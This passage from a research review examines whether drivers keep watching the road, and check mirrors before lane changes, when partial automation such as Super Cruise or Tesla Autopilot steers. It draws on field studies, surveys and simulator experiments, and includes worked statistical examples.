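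A second study, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues' *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, covered 5,829 cars from the 2021 model year and 2.8 million miles of Super Cruise driving over ten months. Reminders occurred in 49% of periods, and drivers resolved the problem without escalation in 90% of cases, almost the same as in the first study. A newer version of the system and different owners therefore made little difference to how often it prompted drivers. Neither study breaks the figures down by how long each person had owned the car, so a stable average could hide a rise among new owners.

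The 2021 cars could also change lanes at the driver's command. With Super Cruise on, drivers changed lanes 54% to 75% less often per mile than without it, and when they did, they usually let the car steer. Owners therefore gain experience with automated lane changes more slowly than you would expect from their mileage. The cars didn't record video, so the data can't show whether drivers looked in the mirror first.

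Both studies also show that owners choose when to use the system, preferring light traffic, dry weather, night-time and roads outside cities. Comparing attention in those conditions with attention in ordinary manual driving could make either manual driving or the automation look worse than it is, because manual drivers have to deal with rush hour, but drivers are more easily distracted on quiet roads whether or not the car is steering. Only comparisons on matched stretches of road avoid this problem. The researchers made such comparisons for hard braking, which was less common with Super Cruise on, but did not measure where drivers looked.

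When the team presented its second study, it had scheduled a third, of 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year that can start lane changes themselves. Meanwhile, use of hands-free systems is growing quickly. Ford reported that BlueCruise use rose by 88% in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how well drivers watch the road.

### What regular users say

The most widely quoted figures on over-trust come from a survey reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The survey covered about 600 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist (a hands-on system from Nissan and Infiniti), with about 200 for each system. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist.

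Users of all three systems also said they were more likely to eat, text or do similar things with the automation on than when driving unassisted. Many had had to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

The gap between 53% and 12% is too wide to be chance, but it may have several causes. IIHS points to the systems' names and to advertising, such as Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, Autopilot owners tended to be younger, and both groups were mostly male. Design may also contribute, since ProPILOT Assist lets drivers adjust the steering without suspending the automation, so they can stay physically involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a later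 survey in which owners of cars that share the steering this way were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the traffic or the road became unnerving.

Like the surveys about system names, this one records opinions rather than behaviour. It also can't show whether the attitude grew with use. People who already believed that cars can drive themselves may have been keener to buy cars with these systems. The survey's figure for lockouts is roughly in line with the fleet data, though. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and refused to restart. Some of them were confusing a brief suspension with a lockout, which would help to explain why the figure is higher than the 32% of cars in the first Super Cruise study.

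### How good a measure is a glance?

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so each of these studies measures a proxy for it. The Volvo trials used what drivers did with their hands, which meant counting a driver who ate an apple with both eyes on the road as distracted, but not one who daydreamed with both hands on the wheel. Glances are a closer measure of whether a driver is supervising the car, but on Volvo's test track some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

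Modern displays make glances harder to interpret. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on several of these studies, explains that one screen may show the route, the car's surroundings and the music. Researchers can't tell from a two-second glance at it whether the driver was supervising the car or choosing a song. Mueller and colleagues had this problem with the Tesla's central screen and counted all use of it as related to driving, which probably makes their drivers look more attentive than they were.

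Researchers also don't know how much a given amount of looking away adds to the risk of a crash when the car is steering. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* provides a model that engineers can use in calculations. It reproduces how drivers looked around on 290 occasions when they turned Autopilot off themselves. All of these were routine, so the model describes normal behaviour rather than behaviour in emergencies.

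For lane changes, the share of time spent looking at the road is an especially poor measure of attention. A one-second check glance takes up only 0.6% of a Super Cruise period of median length, too little to show in any of these averages. Gershon and colleagues also counted mirrors separately from the road, which is sensible when studying a switch-off, but it means that a driver who stopped checking the mirrors and stared straight ahead would score as more attentive.

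## Where do drivers look while the car changes lanes?

Two road studies that address this question directly seem to disagree. In Teslas, drivers looked to the side less when the car changed lanes than when they changed lanes themselves. In cars with Super Cruise, researchers found no significant difference. Both studies use manual lane changes as the baseline, and drivers changing lanes by hand often check less than driving instructors recommend.

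### Before a lane change by hand

The most detailed baseline comes from *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes* (Lee, Olsen and Wierwille, 2004), a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study of 16 commuters in Virginia. Each drove an instrumented saloon for ten days and an instrumented SUV for another ten, with no researcher in the car. Together they changed lanes 8,667 times in 23,949 miles. The researchers examined 500 of these changes closely, including where the driver looked in the three seconds before the car began to move sideways.

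Every driver looked at the road ahead at least once in those three seconds. Before moving left, which on American roads is usually the overtaking side, the probability of looking at the rearview mirror and the left mirror was 52% each. Before moving right, it was 55% for the rearview mirror but only 21% for the right mirror. Drivers moving right have often just passed a slower vehicle, so they may feel they already know what is on their right.

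Lee and colleagues chose the 500 lane changes to favour those that were urgent or had another vehicle close by. Of all the changes they recorded, 91% were not urgent and had no other vehicle close by, so the 500 were not typical. Drivers with more time may do some of their checking more than three seconds before they move.

Even so, a later paper, *Investigating Lane Change Behaviors and Difficulties for Senior Drivers*, also found many missed checks. It uses recordings from a large American study of everyday driving to compare drivers aged 18 to 29, 30 to 49 and 70 to 94. In all three groups, many drivers began to change lanes without looking over their shoulder or in the side mirror. Most relied on their mirrors rather than turning their head.

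Each check covers a different area, so it matters which one a driver leaves out. Lee and colleagues divide the part of the next lane that drivers should monitor into two zones. The nearer zone runs from about a metre ahead of the front bumper to 9 metres behind the rear bumper. The farther one, where a fast vehicle may be approaching, continues to about 49 metres behind. The rearview mirror is useful for the farther zone but can't show a car that is alongside. A driver who checks only that mirror may notice a fast van coming up but miss a motorcycle next to the rear door.

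### Do missed checks lead to crashes?

Lee and colleagues summarise earlier crash research that attributed 75% of lane-change and merging crashes to a driver failing to recognise the danger. Most of the drivers involved made no attempt to avoid the crash, which suggests they never saw the other vehicle.

In *Analysis of Lane-Change Crashes and Near-Crashes*, Fitch, Lee and colleagues (2009) studied video of 241 people who drove their own cars around Washington for about a year. The video showed where drivers were looking, and it included three crashes and 132 near-crashes involving lane changes. In 51 of the near-crashes, the filmed driver had made a planned lane change and almost hit a vehicle in the next lane. Of those who moved left, 17% (about 4 of 24) had not looked at the left mirror, the left window or the rearview mirror in the previous eight seconds. Of those who moved right, 36%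 (about 8 of 22) had not looked at any of the equivalent places.

Most of the drivers who nearly hit someone had therefore looked somewhere relevant. They may have looked too early, checked the wrong mirror, or seen the other vehicle but misjudged its speed. They had very little time to correct a mistake, because once they started to move left, they crossed into the next lane in 1.5 seconds on average, and the two vehicles were closest after 2.3 seconds.

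To judge from the 36% how dangerous it is to skip the checks, we would also need to know how often drivers skip them before safe lane changes. If drivers skipped every check before 10% of safe moves to the right, the odds of having skipped them would be five times as high in the near-crashes as in the safe moves. If the figure were 30%, the odds would be only 1.3 times as high.

*Does Eyeglance Affect Lane Change Safety*, from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, compares drivers' glances before safe lane changes with those before crashes and near-crashes. The researchers used AttenD, an algorithm that continuously scores attention based on where the driver is looking and where they looked in the preceding moments. Scores were higher and steadier before safe lane changes. Drivers who changed lanes safely looked away from the road less often and divided their glances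 more consistently between the road ahead and the surrounding traffic.

This supports a link between orderly scanning and safety. But a driver can lower the score by looking at a phone as well as by scanning traffic badly, so it doesn't show how many crashes a look over the shoulder prevents.

Fitch and colleagues point out that people changing lanes by hand can't watch the vehicle ahead and the next lane at once. Partial driving automation could ease this problem, because the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver looks sideways. Drivers could then check the next lane more thoroughly than they do when changing lanes by hand.

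### Fewer looks to the side in Teslas

The Tesla drivers generally did the opposite. In *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2023) coded where drivers looked before, during and after 2,473 motorway lane changes in everyday driving. The driver steered in some of them, and Tesla's Auto Lane Change, which the driver initiates, steered in the others.

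The researchers compared how often drivers looked at each area. They also used change-point detection, a statistical method for finding when a pattern shifts, such as when drivers go from mainly watching the road ahead to scanning the mirrors. When the car was steering, drivers looked at the adjacent lane and over their shoulder less often before and during the crossing, and at the rearview mirror more often. The differences were larger for moves into the leftmost lane, where traffic is usually fastest.

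Drivers may have divided the work with the car, watching for fast traffic from behind and leaving the area alongside to the blind-spot sensors. Tesla still expects them to check the lane themselves.

The pattern reversed when drivers were leaving the motorway, and they looked at the adjacent lanes more before automated exit manoeuvres than before manual ones. This suggests that drivers don't simply stop checking whenever the car takes over. The car has to change lanes before it reaches the exit, so a driver who isn't sure it will find a gap in time has a reason to look for one. The same drivers may check less when they expect the car to complete the manoeuvre than when they doubt it will.

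Which lane changes drivers chose to make themselves may also explain part of the result. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), a related study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers in more than 691 hours of driving. The drivers used Autopilot more than they drove manually, but they made more lane changes by hand than with Auto Lane Change, so they evidently chose to make many of them themselves.

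If drivers left the easy lane changes to the car, automated changes would involve fewer looks to the side even if automation had no effect on how drivers check. A driver who can see in the rearview mirror that the road behind is empty has less need to look anywhere else. Comparing manual and automated changes in equally dense traffic would show how much of the difference comes from drivers choosing which changes to leave to the car.

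### No difference found with Super Cruise

For *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (2024), Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser lent 12 people in the Washington area a car with Super Cruise for ten days. The drivers first learned how to use the system, practised ordering lane changes and learned how to override them. Of the 698 lane changes the cars attempted, the system initiated 510 and the drivers ordered 188, an average of 43 and 16 per driver respectively.

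Drivers checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder in nearly all completed lane changes, whether they or Super Cruise steered. Neither the number nor the duration of these glances differed significantly between automated and manual changes. Drivers were still checking at the end of the ten days. Llaneras and colleagues concluded that drivers remain vigilant during automated lane changes, but recommended longer studies to find out whether this lasts.

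This study is the more relevant one for cars that start lane changes themselves, because the system initiated nearly three-quarters of the attempts. It is good evidence that drivers don't stop looking as soon as the car takes over. If drivers had checked before only half of the automated changes, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed.

However, these drivers checked unusually often even when they steered. They looked before nearly all lane changes, whereas drivers in the Virginia Tech baseline looked at the rearview or right mirror in the last three seconds before at most 76% of moves to the right. A longer observation period could account for some of this gap, as could the training, which may have made drivers think about lane changes more than usual. Being filmed is a less convincing explanation, because the Virginia commuters also drove research cars with cameras. If the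 training made drivers more careful both when they steered and when the car did, it could have hidden a difference between the two that exists among ordinary owners.

### What can 12 drivers show?

"No significant difference" means that the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the cause of any difference they measured, not that drivers checked equally often. The size of the difference a study could miss depends mainly on how many drivers it tested and how much they varied.

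Suppose that people make two check glances per manual lane change on average. Automation changes this number by a different amount for each driver, with a standard deviation of 0.5 glances. For 12 drivers, the 95% confidence interval then extends this far on either side of the measured difference:

**margin = 2.2 × 0.5 ÷ √12 = 0.32 glances**

The 2.2 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval with a sample of 12. If these drivers made an average of 0.2 fewer glances per lane change with automation, the interval would run from 0.52 fewer to 0.12 more. The researchers would correctly report no significant difference, even though drivers could have dropped a quarter of their glances.

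Under the same assumptions, a study of 12 drivers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 0.44 glances, or 22%. A study would need about 50 drivers to have the same chance of detecting a 10% drop.

Having 698 lane changes doesn't solve this problem, because recording 58 changes by the same person gives a good estimate of that person's habits but little information about other drivers' habits. Noonan and colleagues' 2,473 changes may have the same problem. If they came from about 19 drivers, the number in the related Tesla study, a few drivers with strong habits could account for much of the pattern.

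The average number of glances can also hide a rise in the lane changes that matter most, those made without any check. If drivers made no check before 1% of manual changes and 3% of automated ones, the unchecked share would triple, but the average would fall by only about 0.04 glances, too little for either study to detect.

To show that drivers check equally often, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall in glances would matter, then show that their confidence interval excludes a fall that large. In the example, a fall of 10%, or 0.2 glances, would matter. The margin of error is 0.32 glances, so the interval would include a 10% fall even if the measured difference were zero.

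### Can both results be right?

The two studies may not conflict at all, because they report different things. Noonan and colleagues separated the areas where drivers looked, while Llaneras and colleagues reported the number and duration of check glances overall. A shift from one mirror to another can leave the total unchanged, as these invented figures show:

| Average looks per lane change | Driver steers | Car steers |
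|---|---|---|
| Rearview mirror | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Side mirror or adjacent lane | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Over the shoulder | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **All check glances** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

The total number of check glances does not differ between the two columns, but looks to the side and over the shoulder drop by almost half. If Llaneras and colleagues' drivers changed their glances in the same way as the Tesla drivers, the study's total might not have shown it.

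Finer details of coding are less likely to matter. *Comparing Three Methods of Eye-Glance Transition Coding* compares three ways to code the time when the eyes are moving between two places: adding it to the glance that is ending, adding it to the one that is beginning, or counting it separately. The choice changes the measured length of a brief mirror check, which makes glance durations harder to compare between studies. But if a team uses one method throughout, it will lengthen or shorten glances in both manual and automated lane changes.

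The systems also monitored drivers differently. Super Cruise used a camera, while the Teslas generally used a steering-wheel sensor. A camera system that interrupts drivers when they look at a phone makes them more likely to be free to check the mirrors when the indicator starts. But a system that rewards looking ahead gives drivers no particular reason to look over a shoulder. Neither study compared the same car with and without the camera.

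Super Cruise also started most of its lane changes without the driver asking for them. Without having asked for the change, drivers might not think to check around them, or the unexpected indicator might prompt them to look. Experiments that vary the driver's role in the lane change can separate these effects better than a comparison between brands. *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, by Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, reports one such experiment.

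Novelty is another plausible explanation. In two of the three Volvo groups that Reagan and colleagues followed, distraction rose only in the second half of the month, after a ten-day study would have ended. Llaneras and colleagues' finding that drivers kept checking may therefore apply only to early use.

GM also benefits commercially from a finding that its customers keep checking. Ties to a carmaker can influence which system a team studies, how it trains the drivers and which glances it counts. But such ties aren't evidence that a count is wrong, and Llaneras has also published less welcome results. Cai, Demir and colleagues report that in a 2013 study by Llaneras and others, drivers paid less attention to the road with several automated systems running than with simpler ones.

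The most convincing explanations are that the teams counted glances differently and that drivers chose which lane changes to automate, because neither requires Tesla and Super Cruise drivers to behave differently in the same situation. On present evidence, drivers new to these systems probably still look somewhere useful before most automated lane changes, but the Tesla results give some reason to suspect that they look beside the car less often.

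### Three analyses of one simulator experiment

In a simulator, researchers can give every driver the same lane change. A team at the University of Leeds did this with 29 drivers and published at least three papers on the results. The papers describe the same people and the same drives, so they are not independent studies.

For *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), participants drove in the middle lane of a simulated British motorway. In each of three drives, a slower vehicle moved into their lane 12 times, about 180 metres ahead, and they overtook it on the right. In one drive, they steered throughout. In another, a Level 2 system kept the car in its lane, and drivers had to take back control to overtake. In the remaining drive, they moved the indicator lever and a Level 3 system steered the car into the right-hand lane.

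Only the drive with the Level 3 system included automated lane changes, and the driver initiated each one. The researchers call this condition "conditional automation" in two papers and "full automation" in the third.

Drivers signalled about 6 seconds after the slower vehicle appeared, whether they were steering throughout or the car would make the lane change. When they first had to take back control, they signalled after 7.1 seconds. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers may have used the extra second to check the system and the surrounding traffic. After taking over, drivers steered less steadily than in the manual drive.

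In *The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern*, Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues (2020) analysed where the same drivers looked. One measure was the share of fixations that fell within a small circle around each driver's usual point of gaze on the road. This share averaged about 60% in the manual drive and 53% with the Level 3 system, and the difference was widest when nothing was happening. As drivers prepared to overtake, their gaze patterns in the three drives became more alike. In every drive, their gaze moved away from the road centre in the last two seconds before the car left its lane.

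The researchers also measured gaze dispersion, the standard deviation of the direction of the driver's gaze. Horizontal dispersion is higher when a driver keeps switching between the road and the door mirrors than when the driver stares straight ahead. Averaged over the whole sequence, it did not differ significantly between the three drives. While the car was in the overtaking lane, it was highest with the Level 3 system, probably because drivers had less reason to watch where the car was heading.

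Dispersion measures how widely drivers scan but not what they look at. A driver who glances repeatedly at a field on the left could score the same as one who checks the right-hand mirror. For lane changes, it is more informative to count how many drivers looked towards the right. In the roughly six seconds around the start of the manoeuvre, 100% did so in the manual drive, compared with 90% when they had to take back control and 86% when the car steered.

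The papers disagree about what the drivers had to do. According to Madigan and colleagues, the drivers had to monitor the Level 3 system and the road. Gonçalves and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that participants were told they did not need to monitor the environment in either automated drive. Drivers who didn't look to the right were neglecting their task if they had to monitor the road, but if they were told they didn't need to, it is surprising that 86% looked. The overtaking lane was always empty, so drivers could have learned that there was nothing to see there, but they looked no less often by the twelfth overtake.

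Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues (2019), in *Using Markov Chains to Understand the Sequence of Drivers' Gaze Transitions*, used the same recordings to study the order in which drivers looked at things. They divided the view into five areas: the road centre, the top (including the rearview mirror), the left, the right and the bottom (including the instruments). For each area, they calculated where the eyes went next:

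**probability of moving from A to B = moves from A to B ÷ all moves that start at A**

If a driver's eyes leave the road centre 40 times and go to the right 10 of those times, the probability of looking from the road centre to the right is 25%. Before the lane change, drivers were less likely to look from the road centre to the right or to the rearview mirror in both automated drives than in the manual one. When they had to take back control, they moved their eyes between the instruments and the left more often, perhaps to check whether the system was on.

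The researchers tested 20 possible gaze shifts in three stages of the manoeuvre and two automated drives, making 120 comparisons. About six would be significant by chance, but they report more than 40. However, a lower probability of a shift doesn't always mean fewer mirror checks. If a driver's eyes leave the road centre 20 times and go to the right five times, the probability of that shift is 25%. If they leave it 40 times and go to the right eight times, the probability falls to 20%, although the driver looked right more often.

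The 2020 paper emphasises that drivers' attention around the lane change was similar in all three drives, while the 2019 paper warns that drivers made fewer safety checks. The difference comes partly from how the team defined a look. For the 2020 paper they counted only fixations of at least 200 milliseconds, but for the transitions they used every recorded gaze point, because short mirror glances often don't register as fixations. Since two analyses of the same 29 people gave such different impressions, the disagreement between the Tesla and Super Cruise studies is less surprising.

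### Mirrors and screens between lane changes

Broader research on automated driving can help explain the Tesla drivers' extra looks at the rearview mirror. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a French simulator with a Level 3 system. Participants had no other task and had to take over when prompted.

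Drivers in the study spent a similar share of time looking through the windscreen whether they or the car drove. When the car drove, they looked at a tablet showing the system's status and at the central mirror each about 1.6 times as long as in manual driving. The share of time they spent looking at the speedometer fell to about a third of its level in manual driving, according to the statistical comparison, although the paper's text reports an increase. They looked at the central mirror even more while control passed between them and the car.

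This resembles the shift towards the rearview mirror in Noonan and colleagues' study, so that shift may not be specific to lane changes. Drivers who don't have to steer may use the rearview mirror to keep a general idea of the traffic. But Cai and colleagues did not analyse lane changes separately or measure glances at the side mirrors, so their results can't show whether drivers neglect the area beside the car.

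By contrast, *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a study of handing control back to the driver, found fewer mirror fixations during takeover driving than in manual driving. Across all three mirrors, participants made about 4 fixations during takeover driving and 7.7 in manual driving when the surroundings were simple, and 3.5 and 7.4 when they were more complex. Automation therefore doesn't have one general effect on mirror use. Drivers with time to spare may look at a mirror more often, while those who have just had to take over may be busy with the road and the controls.

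### Would the driver have stopped a bad lane change?

None of these measurements shows whether the driver would have prevented a crash. A driver who sees another vehicle must still judge that the gap is too small and cancel the lane change. On Volvo's test track, some drivers who were watching the road waited too long for the car to act.

Drivers may also check the lane too early. When drivers steer themselves, they can look in the mirror and move a moment later. In a driver-initiated change, they may check the lane, move the lever and then wait while the car searches for a gap. If the car starts to cross six seconds after that check, a vehicle approaching 40 km/h faster has gained 67 metres. A vehicle that was too far back to worry about when the driver looked may now be alongside. A researcher would still record that the driver checked before the lane change.

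A driver who first looks when the car begins to move could see the danger clearly but too late to keep the car in its lane. Hands-free drivers in the month-long Super Cruise trial took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering after the system switched off. In the near-crashes that Fitch and colleagues studied, drivers moving left crossed into the next lane after 1.5 seconds. Automated changes are usually more gradual, though, and a driver who sees a motorcycle may react faster than one who is working out what a warning means.

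To measure this ability, researchers need lane changes that the driver should stop. In the Leeds experiment, the overtaking lane was always empty. On the road, both Super Cruise and Tesla's system are designed to wait when they detect a vehicle in the next lane, so a few thousand ordinary lane changes may include very few where the driver's check would have made a difference.

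## Does it matter whether the driver or the car starts the lane change?

Drivers who steer into the next lane themselves usually look somewhere useful first. Experiments give only weak support to the idea that drivers will also check if the car always waits for their order or approval. Some drivers approve a lane change without looking, and involving drivers in the steering has clearer benefits.

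### Two views of the driver's order

Supporters of driver involvement can point out that drivers who order a lane change aren't surprised when the car moves, because they chose the moment. These drivers also have a reason to consider whether there is room. If they are distracted, they give no order and the car stays in its lane. In its safeguard ratings, IIHS favours systems that leave the driver to start or confirm each change.

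One objection to having the driver start the lane change is that, after several hundred changes in which the car found a safe gap, a driver may flick the indicator automatically, without looking. Doing so adds nothing to the car's own check, and it may leave drivers feeling that they have done their part.

Another objection is that the car may be better at choosing gaps. It measures closing speed directly, and its choice isn't affected by impatience, as that of a driver stuck behind a lorry might be. This objection is weaker for the systems on sale, because the car chooses the gap even when the driver starts the lane change.

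If deciding does prompt checking, drivers should check more often when the car needs their approval than when it will go ahead unless they object.

### Approving or objecting

In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) compared lane changes started by the driver with those started by the car, using a simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Forty people aged 22 to 69 rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 km/h until it reached a queue moving at 20 km/h. Cars in the lane to the right were passing at 60 km/h, ten seconds apart. Each person tried four designs and could take over by hand in any of them.

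| Design | What the car did behind the queue | What the 40 drivers did | Average headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Followed the queue and suggested nothing | 34 changed lanes by hand, 6 stayed | 1.12 s |
| Advise | Advised the driver to take over and overtake | 37 changed lanes by hand, 3 stayed | 0.83 s |
| Approve first | Overtook if the driver pressed a button within 6 seconds | 36 approved, 2 changed lanes by hand, 2 stayed | 0.47 s |
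| Object in time | Overtook after 6 seconds unless the driver pressed a button | 25 let it overtake, 9 changed lanes by hand, 6 stayed | 0.55 s |

The headway is the time between the car and a vehicle in the next lane passing the same point.

Having to approve a lane change didn't make drivers more likely to check the right mirror. With the approve-first design, 11 of the 36 drivers who pressed the button (31%) had not checked it. With the object-in-time design, six of the 25 who let the car go ahead (24%) did not check it before the car moved. Everyone who changed lanes by hand looked at the mirror for at least two seconds before steering.

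With so few drivers, the study can't show that approval made things worse either. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points fewer missed checks with approval to 29 points more. The counts also measure slightly different things. A driver who pressed the button and looked in the mirror a second later would count as not having checked, even if the car hadn't started changing lanes yet.

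Of the 15 drivers who objected, 12 immediately took control, and nine of those 12 then overtook manually. Most of them evidently wanted to change lanes but didn't want the car to choose when. Participants said that six seconds, twice the minimum notice that UN Regulation No 171 normally requires, was too short to decide whether to stop the car from changing lanes while faster vehicles were passing.

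If a car changes lanes unless the driver objects in time, silence also counts as consent, whatever the reason for it. Four of Muslim and colleagues' participants fell asleep at some point while the car was driving. Such a car would change lanes while its driver slept unless it had a way to detect this.

The automated changes left the smallest margins, so the results don't support the claim that cars choose better gaps. The 36 drivers approved lane changes that left an average margin of half a second, though nobody crashed. If the other vehicle was approaching from behind, half a second at 60 km/h is about 8 metres, while the formula in UN Regulation No 79 gives a minimum gap of about 31 metres for the same speeds. The simulated car's programming produced these margins, so they are weak evidence about cars on sale. But the drivers' approval did little to prevent lane changes with small margins.

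The road studies also suggest that having drivers start the lane change is not enough to keep them checking. The Tesla drivers who looked to the side less had started every automated change themselves, while the Super Cruise drivers kept checking even though the system started most of theirs.

How drivers approve a lane change may also matter. *Shift the gaze*, by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, cites an experiment in which drivers monitored less when they confirmed lane changes on a touchscreen than when they used a more natural action, such as steering. Using a touchscreen makes drivers look inside the car when they should be looking at the next lane.

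### What drivers say they want

Participants in Muslim and colleagues' study rated the approve-first design higher for trust, on average, than the object-in-time design. They said approve-first let them assess the traffic and choose when to press the button. However, the researchers did not report this difference in trust as significant. Only the two designs without automated lane changes scored significantly higher for trust than object-in-time.

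Participants also gave those two designs the highest ratings for how much they would like to use each system in the real world. Muslim and colleagues attribute this to drivers not having to make a critical lane-change decision. That explanation is doubtful, because 34 drivers with one design and 37 with the other decided to change lanes anyway, and steered themselves. They may have preferred to keep control of the manoeuvre. *Design and evaluation of cooperative human-machine interface for changing lanes* (2022), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the automated changes as more critical than the manual ones, so drivers may also have disliked how close the other cars came.

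In a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers, respondents "overwhelmingly preferred" driver-initiated lane changes to vehicle-initiated ones, according to IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022). More than half said they would be at least somewhat likely to buy a car with some form of automated lane changing if price were no issue. Among those with a preference about who should start the change, most wanted a version that requires hands on the wheel, including many who preferred hands-free driving within a lane.

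The survey measured what appeals to people before they buy a system, and their preferences may change once they have used one. In a BMW simulator, Dillmann and colleagues asked drivers to rate three kinds of lane change after trying each. Drivers found fully automated changes the most useful and manual ones the least.

The two results can be reconciled. Dillmann and colleagues' participants were playing a quiz in a Level 3 car, so every lane change that needed their help interrupted them. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road anyway, so a car that starts the lane change itself spares them only a movement of the indicator lever. The participants were also BMW employees, who may have favoured their employer's technology.

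### Do lane changes keep a driver ready?

Dillmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether involving drivers in lane changes has another benefit, preparing them for an emergency later in the journey. Their 85 participants each made three rides of about 12.5 minutes, with four lane changes per ride.

In one ride, the car made every lane change alone. In another, it proposed the change, and the driver had to hold the wheel and press the indicator. The car then steered, but it dropped from Level 3 to Level 2, so the driver had to supervise until Level 3 was back on. This is a driver-confirmed lane change, though Dillmann and colleagues call it "semi-automated". In the remaining ride, drivers turned off all the automation and changed lanes by hand.

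At the end of every ride, the vehicle ahead braked hard for a crashed car. The automation sounded an alarm and switched off, leaving drivers less than five seconds to avoid a collision by braking or swerving.

| Average result | Car changed lanes alone | Driver confirmed | Driver steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver began to brake | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time until braking was hardest | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
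| Variation in steering angle when swerving (standard deviation) | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Share of time looking at the road and mirrors between lane changes | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Usefulness rating, from −2 to +2 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Drivers who had taken part in the lane changes reached full braking sooner and swerved more smoothly. They also spent less of the ride looking at the quiz. On most of these measures, confirming a change worked about as well as steering through it.

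However, drivers began to brake latest in the ride with driver-confirmed changes. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that these drivers were unsure what the car would do in an emergency because they had seen it switch between driving alone and helping. Some drivers on Volvo's test track similarly saw the obstacle but waited for the car to act. Asking drivers to share a manoeuvre may keep them involved but leave them less sure whether they or the car is in charge.

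The experiment can't show whether deciding to change lanes produced the benefits. Drivers who confirmed a change also had to hold the wheel, supervise the overtaking, return to the right-hand lane and turn the Level 3 system back on. Any of these could have kept them more alert. The experiment also doesn't show whether drivers checked before changing lanes, because the researchers measured gaze only between the changes and kept the next lane clear.

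### From Level 3 to Level 2

Both simulators represented Level 3 cars, which limits some of the findings more than others.

The share of drivers who skipped the mirror is probably the result that applies least well to Level 2 cars. Level 3 drivers who approve a lane change without looking are not necessarily neglecting a duty. Level 2 drivers should already be watching the traffic, so they may check the mirror more often or need less time to judge the gap. The comparison between designs is more likely to carry over, because drivers at either level can press a button without looking at the mirror.

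The gains in attention that Dillmann and colleagues found may be smaller at Level 2. Their drivers looked at the road and mirrors for only 10% to 14% of the time between lane changes, which would be dangerous in a car that needs supervision. A driver who already watches the road for most of the journey has less room to improve. The smoother steering is more relevant to hands-free Level 2 systems, because drivers using them can also go a long time without touching the wheel.

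At Level 2, too, drivers may be confused about who is in charge. Depending on the settings, a car may wait for approval on some lane changes and start others by itself. Neither experiment tested drivers who switched between these arrangements over weeks of ordinary use.

### Involving the driver through the steering wheel

A car can also involve its driver by letting them steer while the automation is on. In cooperative steering, lane centering continues while the driver steers within the lane. In a non-cooperative system, even a small steering correction by the driver suspends lane centering or turns it off.

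*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative and the Tesla and GM ones were not. Owners watched videos of three motorway scenes, filmed in a car of their own brand. In the first, no other vehicle was near. In the second, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was very close to the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car overtook them.

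IIHS's finding that owners of cooperative systems were less likely to say they would stay hands-free in unnerving situations comes from this survey. They were 40% less likely to say so in the second scene and 48% less likely in the third, after the researchers accounted for how often people usually drove hands-free. There was almost no difference in the first. These are relative differences between small shares of owners. In the third scene, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners.

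Most owners in all four groups believed that their system was cooperative, so conscious knowledge of the design can't easily explain the difference. Owners may have learned from the feel of the wheel that steering is worthwhile, or more cautious people may buy Fords and Nissans. Mueller and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do, and the car stayed in its lane in every scene.

An overtaking experiment comes closer to a lane change. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people from Delft in a simulated Level 2 car on a two-way country road. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h and repeatedly pulled into the opposite lane to pass slower traffic. At some point in every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

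With shared control, the driver and the car could apply force to the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the car stopped steering when the driver applied force to the wheel, and gradually resumed after the driver had eased off for more than a second. The car followed the same planned path in both arrangements, so they differed only in how the driver intervened.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers started timing the response when the driver's force opposed the car's in one arrangement, and when the driver gained full authority in the other. The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which doesn't depend on when timing started, was also longer with shared control, but only by about 0.35 standard deviations.

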